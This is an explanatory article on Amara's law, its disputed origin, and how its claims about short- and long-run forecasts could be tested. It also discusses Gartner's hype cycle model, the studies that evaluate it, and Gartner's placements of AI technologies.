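# Amara's law, hype cycles and forecasts made during technology booms

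## Amara's law and its origin

Amara's law is a saying about technology forecasts, usually worded as "We tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and ..." People who work in technology quote it to caution against both early excitement and the disappointment that tends to follow. The hype cycle, a model from the consulting firm Gartner, builds on the same idea. In this model, expectations of a technology peak, collapse and then recover.

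Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer who became a professional forecaster. He worked at the Stanford Research Institute, a laboratory in Menlo Park, California, from 1952 to 1970. He helped develop an early computer called ERMA there, rose to vice president, and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford University in 1958, according to his obituary in The Almanac, his local newspaper. A colleague's tribute, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (Boing Boing, 2008), adds that he worked with the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart on the proposals that led to Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center. In 1970 Amara became president of the Institute for the Future, a young non-profit think tank, which he ran until 1990.

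The Institute's clients were companies, government agencies and foundations that had to make decisions about the coming decade, and under Amara it began an annual ten-year forecast for them. "It is not enough to look at trends," he told The Almanac in 1977. He cared about which choices a client had and what would follow from each. His saying is the kind of advice given to people who are about to commit money, and nobody claims that he derived it from data.

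### Who said it first

The usual accounts credit Amara with the sentence without citing anything he wrote. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates it to 1978 but names no report, speech or interview. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law*, an essay on the same saying, has Amara telling it to colleagues in the 1960s, also without a reference. The archive of the Institute for the Future lists a report by Amara from January 1978, *Planning, Futures, and the Skeptics*, which could well contain a remark like this one. But the archive entry gives only a title and some keywords, so the 1978 date remains undocumented for now.

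The best testimony comes from Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked for Amara from 1984. Matt Ridley's column for The Times, *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, includes Saffo's account as a footnote. Saffo expected the first instance to be in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s, and was certain he had written the idea down in research journals in the mid-1980s. (Amara joined the Institute only in 1970, so a report from the 1960s would probably be among the Stanford Research Institute's papers.) Saffo wrote that Amara did not name the law, was a bit uncomfortable with the name, and thought of it as an observation rather than a law. The account is decent evidence that Amara said it but weak evidence of when, because Saffo, a friend, was recalling something that happened before they met, and his dates are a little loose. The same note gives Amara's death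 as the early 2000s, but he died on the last day of 2007.

The name was in use by 2001. In June of that year, Richard Dalton of the Institute wrote to David Isenberg, who had credited the remark to Saffo in a newsletter, to explain that it was really "Amara's Law". Brian Atkins (2001), in *Amara's law*, forwarded the correction to a mailing list a month later. Dalton also mentioned that people at the Institute disagreed about the exact wording. This makes the law harder to test, because any test depends heavily on whether Amara meant a technology's "effect" or something less specific.

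Unlike Amara's law, J.C.R. Licklider's version can be traced to a dated book. Licklider was a computer scientist who directed Project MAC, a computing research programme at MIT. History of Information's *J.C.R. Licklider Issues "Libraries of the Future"* describes his 1965 book, *Libraries of the Future*, as a study of what libraries might be at the end of the twentieth century. In it he cited "a modern maxim" that people "overestimate what can be done in one year" and "underestimate what can be done in five or ten years". By calling it a maxim, Licklider indicated that it was not his own invention, so some form of the idea was circulating before 1965. Saffo thought so too, and traced vaguer forms back to the early 1900s. He also pointed to the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations*, from the early 1960s, dealt with how new practices spread. Saffo credited Amara with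 stating the idea crisply and applying it to business forecasting, which seems about right on the available evidence.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also published a version of the saying. The quotation site WIST (2023) traces it to the afterword of the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, where Gates wrote that people often overestimate the next two years and underestimate "what will happen in ten". Some people therefore call the saying Gates's law, although he was repeating an idea that was at least thirty years old. Other attributions are less well supported. Farnam Street has seen the line attributed to the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the management writer Peter Drucker and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. An encyclopedia article, *Computers*, credits the principle to the inventor Ray Kurzweil in connection with a 2005 book, which came forty years after Licklider's version.

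These versions make slightly different claims. Licklider wrote about what can be done, Gates about what will happen, and Amara (if the usual wording is his) about the effect of a technology. Licklider and Gates also gave numbers of years, so a reader can check their versions against what happened in that time. Amara's version has only "the short run" and "the long run", and a defender of the law can stretch either one to fit an inconvenient case.

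### Ridley's fifteen years

If people expect too much of an innovation at first and too little in the end, they must get it about right at some point in between. Ridley reckons that "these days" this point is about 15 years out, and that people expect too much over the first ten years and too little over the first twenty.

The first half of this is sound. Under the law, the effect people expect in each future year is above the actual effect early and below it later, so the two must cross unless one of them jumps. When they cross depends on how fast each grows. In an invented example, both start at one unit, people expect ten more units every year, and the actual effect doubles every two years. After ten years people expect 101 units and have 32. After twenty they expect 201 and have 1,024. The two cross a little after year 14, which is close to Ridley's figure. If the actual effect doubles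 every three years, they cross at nearly year 24. A single figure for all technologies would therefore be surprising, because it could hold only if expectations and real growth kept roughly the same relation from one technology to the next.

Ridley's own examples do not agree on fifteen years either, so the figure is best taken as an experienced writer's guess. Inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos, turbines and motors by 1885, but electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century, more than fifteen years later. William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer* imagined a world of linked computers, and Ridley writes that this vision looked "a bit overrated" when the dot-com bubble burst fifteen years or so later. Steam fits better. Richard Trevithick developed the first steam locomotive in 1802, and by 1814 most people had dismissed the idea, just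 as George Stephenson was starting to build the engine that led to the railways. Electricity, the internet and steam also all eventually succeeded. A technology that excited people and then failed would count against the second half of the law, but Ridley's column does not discuss one.

Another difficulty is deciding when the fifteen years begin. Ridley mostly counts from an invention or its announcement, whereas a forecaster counts from the day of the forecast. For a technology with a long history, the results can be very different. Ridley notes that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, have existed in rudimentary form since the 1960s. Fifteen years from then ended decades ago, but a forecaster would restart the count with each new forecast.

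### Horizons, booms and kinds of forecast

The *horizon* of a forecast is the number of years between when it is made and the date it is about. A builder who says in 2026 that a house will be ready in 2028 has made a forecast with a horizon of two years. *Libraries of the Future*, a 1965 book about the end of the century, had a horizon of about 35 years. "Short run" and "long run" become usable once they refer to horizons, because anyone can work out the horizon of a dated forecast.

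A *boom* is a period in which investment in a technology and public attention to it rise far faster than its use. The internet of the late 1990s is the familiar example. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column on the economics of the saying, describes the world as "abuzz with excitement" about the internet by 1995. In 1998, according to a Pew Research Center report that Farnam Street cites, 41% of Americans used the internet, and less than a third of those users had bought anything online. Fewer than one American in seven had therefore shopped online, at a time when investors were paying extraordinary prices for shares in online shops.

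A *boom-time forecast* is a dated or numerical forecast published during such a period, whether it is optimistic or sceptical. A sceptic's 1998 prediction that online shopping would stall by 2003 therefore qualifies. A fair count needs both kinds, because a collection of only enthusiasts' forecasts would almost inevitably be too early on the whole, simply because of how they were selected.

Forecasts also differ in whether they are about a technology's *capability* (what it can do), its *adoption* (how many people or firms use it) or its *economic effect* (how that use changes output, jobs or prices). People who argue over whether a technology has "arrived" are often talking about different things.

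Digitopoly uses digital music as an example of how far apart capability, adoption and economic effect can be in time. The MP3 format made music files small enough to send across a network while keeping the sound acceptable. That solved the engineering problem, and a forecast about capability would have come true at that point. The file-sharing service Napster then showed that people wanted music this way, but there were no licences, no settled law and no workable means of paying. Legal buying took hold only after standards bodies and patent holders had agreed on a successor format, AAC, with predictable licensing terms, and Apple had built the iPod and its iTunes shop around it. The economic effect took longest. Streaming and subscriptions changed how the industry produces, distributes and sells music over roughly two decades. Revenues fell for part of that time, and a reasonable observer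 might have concluded that the importance of digital music had been exaggerated.

So an enthusiast of the Napster years who said "digital music will change everything by 2005" could have been right about the technology, half right about its use and wrong about the business. Electricity followed the same order, with working motors by 1885 and changed factories a generation later. Economists attribute the lag mostly to the slow work of fitting a new tool into existing firms and habits. Anyone scoring a forecast first has to know whether it was about capability, adoption or economic effect. Otherwise they might mark a capability forecast wrong because the economic effect came late, or treat an impressive demonstration as proof of adoption.

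An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level, such as human-level performance across most work. The best timelines give a probability for each year. For example, a forecaster might put the chance at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The median is 2040, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and people who quote a timeline as a single date usually mean the median. If this forecast were made in 2026, its median horizon would be 14 years. The single date leaves out the one-in-four chance that the event comes after 2060 or never.

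Most AI timelines forecast when machines could do the work, not how many firms will use them for it or what will then happen to wages. Amara's law, as usually worded, is about effects, so anyone who uses it to argue that AI timelines are too short is extending it, perhaps reasonably, and relying on something closer to Licklider's maxim about what can be done. The direction of the correction is not obvious either. Under the law, a forecast of great change within three years is probably too bold, but a forecast of modest change over thirty years is probably too timid. A median horizon of 14 years is almost exactly where Ridley would make no correction.

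Do forecasts made during technology booms tend to predict events too early, and are today's AI timelines forecasts of that kind? Answering these questions requires a record of what people forecast during earlier booms, with dates, and of what then happened. Quoting Amara's law can't settle them, because the saying sounds equally wise whether or not it is true.

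## How to state the law so that it can be tested

Amara's saying is about short-run and long-run forecasts and doesn't mention booms. People who quote it during a boom usually also claim that excitement raises forecasts and that, as a result, forecasts made during the excitement predict developments too early. Each of these three claims needs its own data, and any one could be false while the others are true.

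### Three claims and what would refute them

The *horizon claim*, which is the closest to Amara's wording, is that forecasts are too high at short horizons and too low at long ones. To test it, a researcher has to collect numerical forecasts at many horizons, subtract the actual outcome from each, and average the differences for each horizon. If the claim is true, the averages start positive and turn negative as the horizon lengthens. If they have the same sign throughout, half of the claim is false, and if they start negative and turn positive, both halves are false.

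*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) runs this kind of test on the costs of technologies, at horizons of 1 to 20 years. Up to 11 years ahead, the errors had no statistically significant bias. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, the reverse of what the second half of the law requires, though there were much less data and fewer technologies at those horizons. The result is a reason to doubt that technologies routinely improve faster than their past trends in the long run. But it doesn't show whether people expect too little of technologies, which was Amara's claim, because the forecasts came from a statistical formula.

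The *boom claim* is that forecasts made during a boom are higher, or put events sooner, than forecasts made at other times. It can be tested without waiting for outcomes, by asking comparable people the same question before, during and after a boom. If their answers don't change, the claim is false. If their answers do change, the forecasters may still be right, because the technology may have improved in the meantime. For example, if forecasters in a quiet year put an event 20 years away, forecasters in the boom put it 12 years away, and it happens 12 years after the boom forecast, then the boom made the forecasts more accurate.

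The *too-early claim* is that events forecast during booms arrive, on average, later than forecast. It is false if they arrive, on average, on time or early. Testing it requires only boom-time forecasts and their outcomes. Showing that the boom caused the error also requires forecasts from quiet years, since those may be too early by just as much.

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, kept these questions apart for a different kind of forecast: governments' predictions of their own budgets and economic growth, in 33 countries. Across good years and bad, the growth forecasts were too high by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 two years ahead and 1.8 three years ahead. Frankel then compared each error with how far the economy stood above its long-run trend when officials made the forecast. The state of the economy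 in the year being forecast would not work for this comparison, because it is part of the outcome. Each extra per cent above trend was associated with about 0.2 points more over-optimism one year ahead and about 0.7 three years ahead.

A similar test of technology forecasts would need to include normal years as well as booms and slumps. The three-year forecasts were 1.6 points too high even when the economy was exactly on trend, so an analyst who had looked only at booms would have blamed booms for an error that was largely present without them. Officials were also more over-optimistic in slumps than in normal years, apparently because they expected booms to last and slumps to pass, so comparing booms with slumps alone would have hidden part of the effect. The method would transfer to technology given a yearly measure of how strong a boom was, such as investment, but the figures would not,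 because government growth forecasts have political motives behind them and three years is a short horizon for a technology.

The boom claim and the too-early claim may also be linked. Halperin and Mazlish, who studied average survey expectations about the economies of 89 countries, found that at every horizon unusually high forecasts are too high and unusually low ones too low. If that were also true of technology, showing that booms produce unusually high forecasts would go most of the way toward showing that those forecasts are wrong. The same pattern would count equally against the gloomy forecasts that people make after a crash. But it is far from certain that the finding extends to technology, because forecasters can learn from growth figures that come out every year, whereas a particular technology arrives only once.

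### A worked example

Adoption of a successful technology often follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. Suppose that the share of households using some device after *t* years is

100 / (1 + exp(−0.3(*t* − 15))) per cent.

In this logistic curve, 15 is the year when half of households have the device, and 0.3 sets how steep the curve is in the middle. At the start, a forecaster expects adoption to rise by a steady 3 percentage points a year.

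| Years ahead | Forecast | Actual (about) | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 5% | +10 points |
| 10 | 30% | 18% | +12 points |
| 15 | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| 20 | 60% | 82% | −22 points |
| 25 | 75% | 95% | −20 points |

This is the pattern in Amara's law. The two lines cross shortly before year 14, at about 42% adoption. The forecast then stays too low for about 19 years. It catches up around year 33 because nearly every household has the device by then and adoption can barely rise further.

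The example illustrates the law but is not evidence for it, because whoever sets it up chooses both the curve and the forecaster. If the forecaster instead expects adoption to rise 5 points a year on the same curve, the forecast is 25% at year 5, 50% at year 10 and 100% at year 20, while actual adoption is about 5%, 18% and 82%. This forecaster is too high throughout and never underestimates adoption in the long run. A forecaster who expects 1 point a year is about right at year 5 and far too low after that. We need to look at real forecasts to find out which of these forecasters resembles real ones.

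In the thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) compiled 120 historical growth paths and found them systematically asymmetric, unlike a logistic curve, whose second half mirrors its first. Wagenvoort also warns that the standard methods for fitting an S-curve to early data tend to underestimate the final level, and that this bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. A long-run forecast can therefore be too low for purely statistical reasons, even if the forecaster is neither excited nor disappointed.

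### Timing errors and delay ratios

Many forecasts are about when something will happen, so their errors are measured in years. The *signed timing error* is the year an event happened minus the year forecast. It is positive if the forecast was too early and negative if it was too late. The *delay ratio* is the number of years the event took divided by the number of years forecast. If someone in 2000 forecasts an event for 2010 and it happens in 2015, the signed timing error is +5 years and the delay ratio is 1.5. The ratio is useful because a five-year miss is much more serious for a ten-year forecast than for a fifty-year one.

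The same S-curve and the same steady forecaster give these figures:

| Adoption reaches | Year forecast | Actual year | Signed timing error | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 | 9.2 | +4.2 | 1.84 |
| 30% | 10 | 12.2 | +2.2 | 1.22 |
| 45% | 15 | 14.3 | −0.7 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 20 | 16.4 | −3.6 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.7 | −6.3 | 0.75 |

Adoption reaches 15% about four years later than forecast and 60% nearly four years sooner. Taken literally, then, Amara's law does not justify pushing every forecast date back, and someone who cites it to do so is using only its first half.

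Averages over all horizons can mislead. The mean signed timing error in the table is about −0.9 years, which makes the forecasts look slightly too late, but the mean delay ratio is about 1.12, which makes them look slightly too early. The averages disagree because the largest error in years is at the longest horizon and the largest ratio is at the shortest. A large collection of forecasts could therefore have almost no average bias and still fit the law, so a test of the horizon claim has to analyze each horizon separately.

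Rules for counting successes can hide the pattern as well. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counts a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 passes if the event came between 1997 and 2003. This is the same as a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. By that rule the forecaster in the table fails on the 15% mark and passes on everything else, including the 75% mark, which is out by more than six years. (Mullins also reports signed errors, which avoid the problem, except for events that haven't happened yet and so have no timing error at all.)

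Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, using a rule with a different limitation. They counted a forecast as entirely true if the technology existed by 2020. This makes sense for judging whether an army could have relied on the forecasts. But a system that appeared in 2001 passes in the same way as one that appeared in 2019, so the scores can show that forecasters expected a technology too soon, but never that they expected it too late. Even high scores therefore can't be used to test the second half of the law.

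Some forecasts don't predict when something will first happen, so they can't be early or late. For example, one forecast that Mullins scored was that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned the study, later cautioned that treating every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen had led to counterintuitive judgements in many cases.

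### Where the short run ends

To apply the law to a forecast, one has to decide whether its horizon is short or long. Amara's wording defines neither, and the versions with numbers conflict, because ten years is the long run for Licklider and Gates but the short run for Ridley. If someone in 2026 expects human-level AI in 2036, that forecast is probably too late by Gates's version and probably too early by Ridley's.

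The answer also depends on what the forecast is about. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a 2026 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A finished product typically takes another twenty years or more to spread widely, even if it is software, which costs nothing to copy. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks thinks reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of use at scale. These are one engineer's estimates from memorable cases, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. If they are even roughly right, a horizon of 25 years is long for a forecast about capability and short for one about economic effect.

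GPS, the American satellite navigation system, fits both halves of the law, and *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, an earlier essay by Brooks, uses it to argue that optimists and pessimists can each read the law their own way. The first satellites went up in 1978 to help the US military deliver munitions precisely. The programme was nearly cancelled repeatedly in the 1980s, and the military first used it for that purpose in 1991. Someone who in 1978 had expected that use by 1985 would have had a signed timing error of +6 years and a delay ratio of nearly 1.9. A forecast from 1978 of how many civilians would be navigating by satellite in 2018 would very probably have been far too low. But in 1988 the law would have supported both a pessimist who pointed to ten years of disappointment and an optimist who replied that ten years was still the short run.

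One way to make the law testable is to define the short and long run before looking at the outcomes, for instance as one to five years and twenty or more. Another is to use one set of technologies to find the horizon at which forecasts switch from overestimating to underestimating a technology's effects, and then check whether forecasts for a fresh set switch at about the same horizon. If the horizon is different every time, the law may still be true of each technology in hindsight, but it can't be used to correct a forecast.

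### Why the second half is hard to test

Few booms leave behind dated numerical forecasts for 20 or 30 years ahead. Most technology forecasts for business look one to five years ahead, according to Kott and Perconti, who describe assessments of long-term accuracy as almost non-existent. They also point out that *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) excludes forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers. The exclusion is understandable statistically, but those forecasts are the ones most needed to test the law's second half.

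Long-term predictions made during a boom are often too vague to score. Ridley recalls that when scientists released the first draft of the human genome in 2000, President Bill Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation. Clinton gave no date, and he committed himself to very little by saying "conceivable".

Even a forecast with a date may be too vague to test the law. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As computer networks grew, this came true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Measured from the midpoint of the range, 1981, the forecast was about right or even too late if thousands are enough, but more than twenty years too early if it takes billions. The law is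 about the direction of such errors, which here depends on how the scorer reads "wide access".

Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are, and scorers sometimes remove the qualifications they do give. To make forecasts comparable, Kott and Perconti rewrote statements that a technology might be available by 2020, if research went well enough, as statements that it would be. This makes scoring possible, but it makes cautious forecasts look as confident as reckless ones.

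People may also underestimate a technology by failing to think of what it will do. Digitopoly argues that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because it grew out of experiments by hundreds of thousands of firms and users, and the knowledge needed to foresee it did not exist in any one place. If that is right, many long-run underestimates are forecasts that nobody made, so there is no number to compare with the outcome. Counting a missing forecast as a forecast of zero would make the test worthless, because every technology that succeeded in an unexpected way would confirm the law. A stricter test would use only effects that people put numbers on, though it would miss some of what Amara probably had in mind.

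Finally, "the long run" has no end date. If a technology has disappointed people for thirty years, a defender of the law can always reply that the technology's great effects are still to come, so the law can be confirmed but never refuted. To avoid this, a tester has to set a deadline in advance, say thirty years after the forecast, and score whatever has happened by then. Such a test can take decades. Brooks (2019), in *predictions scorecard*, reviewed a set of dated predictions from January 2018 about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and planned to repeat the review every year for 32 years. The last date in the predictions is 1 January 2050.

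## How the hype cycle model works and how many technologies follow it

Unlike Amara's law, which concerns how far ahead a forecast looks, the hype cycle concerns when the forecast is made. Under Gartner's model, a forecast made at the height of the excitement should be too optimistic, and one made after the collapse may be too gloomy. If technologies followed the curve, anyone who knew a technology's position on it would know which way to correct a forecast about that technology.

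### From a magazine sketch to an annual chart

Howard Fosdick sketched the hype cycle in a magazine shortly before Jackie Fenn, who had joined Gartner in 1994, drew the firm's version for a research report in 1995. Fenn named each stage, and the chart was so popular with clients and other analysts that Gartner made it an annual publication. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a guide for the firm's clients, credit Fosdick "and others" with noticing that hype precedes maturity.

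By 2019 Gartner was publishing around 100 hype cycles a year on about 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019). The best-known hype cycle covers emerging technologies in general, and Gartner chose only 25 for the 2024 edition (Gartner, 2024).

Descriptions of the axes vary. The 2003 chart plots visibility against maturity, while THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) describes the axes of a recent chart as expectations and time. Visibility can be high when expectations are low, because people may talk constantly about a technology they expect to fail. A curve plotted against maturity has no dates, so it can't be wrong about when a technology will reach each stage.

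### The five phases

The cycle begins with a *technology trigger*, which may be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release. At first, only laboratory prototypes exist. Press coverage then builds, start-ups raise their first money, and a few adventurous companies try expensive early products. Linden and Fenn's example is the Bluetooth headset, which cost $200 in 2002 although its chips would probably eventually cost about $5. At the *peak of inflated expectations*, small vendors crowd into the market, but most companies are still only looking into the technology and almost nobody has adopted it.

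When the early products disappoint, the technology enters the *trough of disillusionment*. The press loses interest, vendors merge or close, and the survivors improve their products. On the *slope of enlightenment*, second- and third-generation products appear and companies learn where the technology is useful. Adoption is often well under 5% of the potential market when this stage begins. It reaches about 30% at the *plateau of productivity*, where mainstream adoption accelerates and the hype cycle ends.

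Gartner's analysts position a technology by agreeing on how much hype surrounds it and how mature it is. Linden and Fenn explain that hype counts for more early in the curve, when there is little other evidence, and that analysts later rely mainly on evidence about performance and adoption. A position near the peak is therefore mostly a judgement about publicity. The same technology can also have very different positions on different charts. In Linden and Fenn's example, speech recognition could be on the slope in call centres while still in the trough on desktop computers.

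Analysts also estimate how long a technology will take to reach the plateau, which is the closest the model comes to a dated forecast. In the 2003 guide, "fast-track" technologies take two to four years, "normal" ones five to eight, and "long-fuse" ones a decade or two. Signs of a long fuse include a science-fiction fascination with the technology that far exceeds what it can do, a need for advances in basic science, and a dependence on scarce skills or new infrastructure. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, took 10 to 15 years to move from universities into mainstream use.

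In principle anyone can calculate delay ratios for these estimates, but the start of the plateau is hard to date. It begins when about 30% of the "target audience" has adopted the technology, and Linden and Fenn accept that this audience may change along the way. A device that ends up selling only to hospitals could reach 30% of hospitals many years before it reached 30% of the market its makers first had in mind.

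### Two curves added together

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, explain the shape of the hype cycle as the sum of two curves: a bell-shaped curve of excitement, which spreads from person to person and then dies away, and an S-curve of the technology's maturity. The height of the hype cycle comes almost entirely from excitement at first and from maturity at the end. The trough comes in between, when people have lost interest and the technology isn't yet good enough to win them back.

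Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, turned this picture into a formula. If the bell has a height of 1, the combined curve is

H(*t*) = 4E / (1 + E)² + *h* / (1 + E × exp(*rd*)), where E = exp(−*r*(*t* − *T*)).

Here *T* is the year excitement peaks, and *r* sets how quickly it rises and fades. The second part of the formula is the S-curve, which lags the bell curve by *d* years and levels off at *h*. Both parts use the same *r* because Campani and Vaglio assume that technology builds on the running total of earlier research, and the running total of this bell curve is an S-curve.

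The table shows three cases, all with excitement peaking in year 10 and *r* set to 0.5. In the first two, the technology matures to half the height of the peak, after a delay of two years in one case and eight in the other. In the third, it never matures, so *h* is zero.

| Year | Two-year delay | Eight-year delay | Never matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
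| 14 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Only the eight-year delay produces Gartner's shape, with a low point of about 0.30 in year 17. With a two-year delay, the technology matures while people are still excited about it, so the curve falls to its plateau without a trough.

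Whether the curve has a trough depends on what is left late in the process, when the remaining excitement is about 4E and the maturity still to come is about *h* × exp(*rd*) × E. Both shrink at the same rate, so the curve rises at the end only if *h* × exp(*rd*) is greater than 4, or equivalently, if *rd* is greater than ln(4/*h*). With the values in the table, a trough forms only if the delay is more than 4.2 years. That threshold would be 2.8 years if the plateau were as high as the peak, and 5.5 years if it were a quarter as high. A trough is also more likely when excitement fades quickly.

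Campani and Vaglio tested the formula on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), which are used in displays, with scientific papers per year as the bell curve and patents per year as the S-curve. Research took off in 1990 and patents about five years later. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, as the formula requires, but there was no trough, which they attributed to the short delay between the two curves. They found similar results in several other fields, including the carbon molecule C60, with delays of four to six years. Their data therefore support the two component curves better than the trough the model is known for.

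The sum is also somewhat arbitrary, because papers and patents have no common unit. Campani and Vaglio followed Gartner's drawing and scaled papers to a maximum of 1 and patents to a maximum of 0.5. A different scale would have given a different total. Gartner's own version has the same problem, because excitement and maturity have no common unit either.

A peak and a collapse can appear without any change in the technology. In the model of Hashemi and colleagues, enthusiastic opinions about an innovation enter a shared pool, and a fixed number of experts read the oldest ones first. If an opinion has been in the pool for less than a threshold time, the experts return it as new. If it has been there longer, it has turned sceptical and they discard it. While the pool is small, experts reach opinions quickly and return them, so the pool grows. Eventually the delays pass the threshold, a batch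 of opinions turns sceptical together, and the pool empties fast.

Hashemi and colleagues show that slow learning is enough to produce both the boom and the bust, though not that it does so in practice. We therefore can't judge from either whether the technology is any good. Recovery would have to come from the maturity curve, which they deliberately leave out.

### Tests against Gartner's own charts

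Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for the energy and utilities sector from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaic generation and a way of making electricity from gasified coal), they also counted news articles and search requests to measure publicity and interest independently of Gartner's judgement. They strongly criticized Gartner's approach and urged the company to base its analyses on an explicit mathematical model. Three technologies from one sector are too few to show how often the curve is wrong, but the criticism of the method still holds because nobody outside Gartner can check a technology's placement without a stated rule.

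Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with the firm's reports. The result is harder to dismiss because the data came from Gartner, so the mismatch can't be attributed to another source's measure of hype. Dedehayir and Steinert still thought it was worth looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within existing life-cycle models and not necessarily with Gartner's curve.

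The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well." Few technologies had gone through a recognisable hype cycle. The charts had also missed major technologies even as these were becoming mainstream, as a blog summary, *Worth Reading* (2020), notes, and many of the technologies that did appear had died. The omissions matter to anyone who uses the charts as a record of technology in general, because a technology that spreads without much excitement may never get onto a chart. The charts therefore probably make hype look more common than it is.

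The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work by tracing breakthrough technologies over time, using Gartner's placements and some calculations of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of these technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again.

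Put together, the two estimates give a rough idea of what happens to everything else. If four in ten recover from the trough, and these make up a fifth of all the technologies, then about half of the technologies fall into the trough in the first place. Out of 100, then, roughly 50 never have that kind of bust, 30 have one and stay down, and 20 recover. (This assumes that both estimates cover the same set of technologies.)

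Railways and the internet are among the 20. Investors in both lost a great deal of money in a crash, but the tracks and fibre-optic cables they had funded made later growth possible. Cloud computing and social media, by contrast, spread steadily without a bust. Home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes have gone through excitement and disappointment but have so far made no real comeback.

The six in ten will probably fall as time passes, because a technology in the trough may recover later. In 2003, for example, Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among the "ghost" technologies, which work but don't attract enough customers. A tally of failures that year could reasonably have included it, but streaming later made it ordinary. A technology may also vanish from the charts because other products have absorbed it. But even if half of The Economist's apparent failures eventually recovered, three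 in ten of the technologies that entered the trough would never come out.

### Technologies that leave the curve

Gartner responds to such findings by saying, as it long has, that some technologies drop off the curve. Linden and Fenn write that "extinct" technologies become obsolete before they reach the plateau, usually because a competitor overtakes them, as digital high-definition television overtook the analogue kind. "Phoenix" technologies repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disillusionment. Fast-track technologies, such as text messaging, skip both the peak and the trough. Gartner's 2018 guide, which the technology critic David Gerard quotes, includes a category for innovations that are "obsolete before plateau" because they fail in the market or something better replaces them.

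Gartner therefore doesn't promise that every technology will recover. Its 2003 guide tells clients to expect that "most technologies will inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment", but this covers only the first half of the curve. In its current description of the method, the firm asks when bold claims will pay off, "if at all".

With these exceptions, the model rules out very little. A technology may boom and recover, boom and die, boom repeatedly, or never boom, and Gartner has a name for each. The names describe what happened well enough, but most of them can only be applied afterwards. Gerard complains about people who ignore the exceptions and argue that their technology must succeed next because it has failed. The drawing of the cycle encourages this argument because its line always goes back up.

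Gartner's analysts have also claimed more for the model than the guide does. In 2008 Fenn and a colleague, Mark Raskino, published *Mastering the Hype Cycle*. According to a review, *A model for picking technology winners?*, they claimed to offer managers a proven way to anticipate innovation in their industry, but "proven" is too strong given the tests since then.

### Where Gartner has put AI

*Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that Gartner had placed machine learning, in which programs learn from data, at the peak of its 2016 emerging-technologies chart. Gartner placed "general purpose machine intelligence" at the trigger that year, more than ten years from the plateau, according to *Why the 2016 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies is all about Data* (The Digital Speaker, 2016).

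Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). By 2023 it was at the top of Gartner's separate chart for AI, and a year later THE Journal found it close to the edge of the trough. In a June 2024 report quoted in 404 Media's *generative ai hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment* (2024), Gartner wrote that investment in AI had reached a new high but that generative AI had mostly "yet to deliver its anticipated business value".

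Gartner deserves some credit for listing generative AI in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release made it famous. But the firm chooses a new set of technologies every year, and with that many choices it is likely to spot a few successes early.

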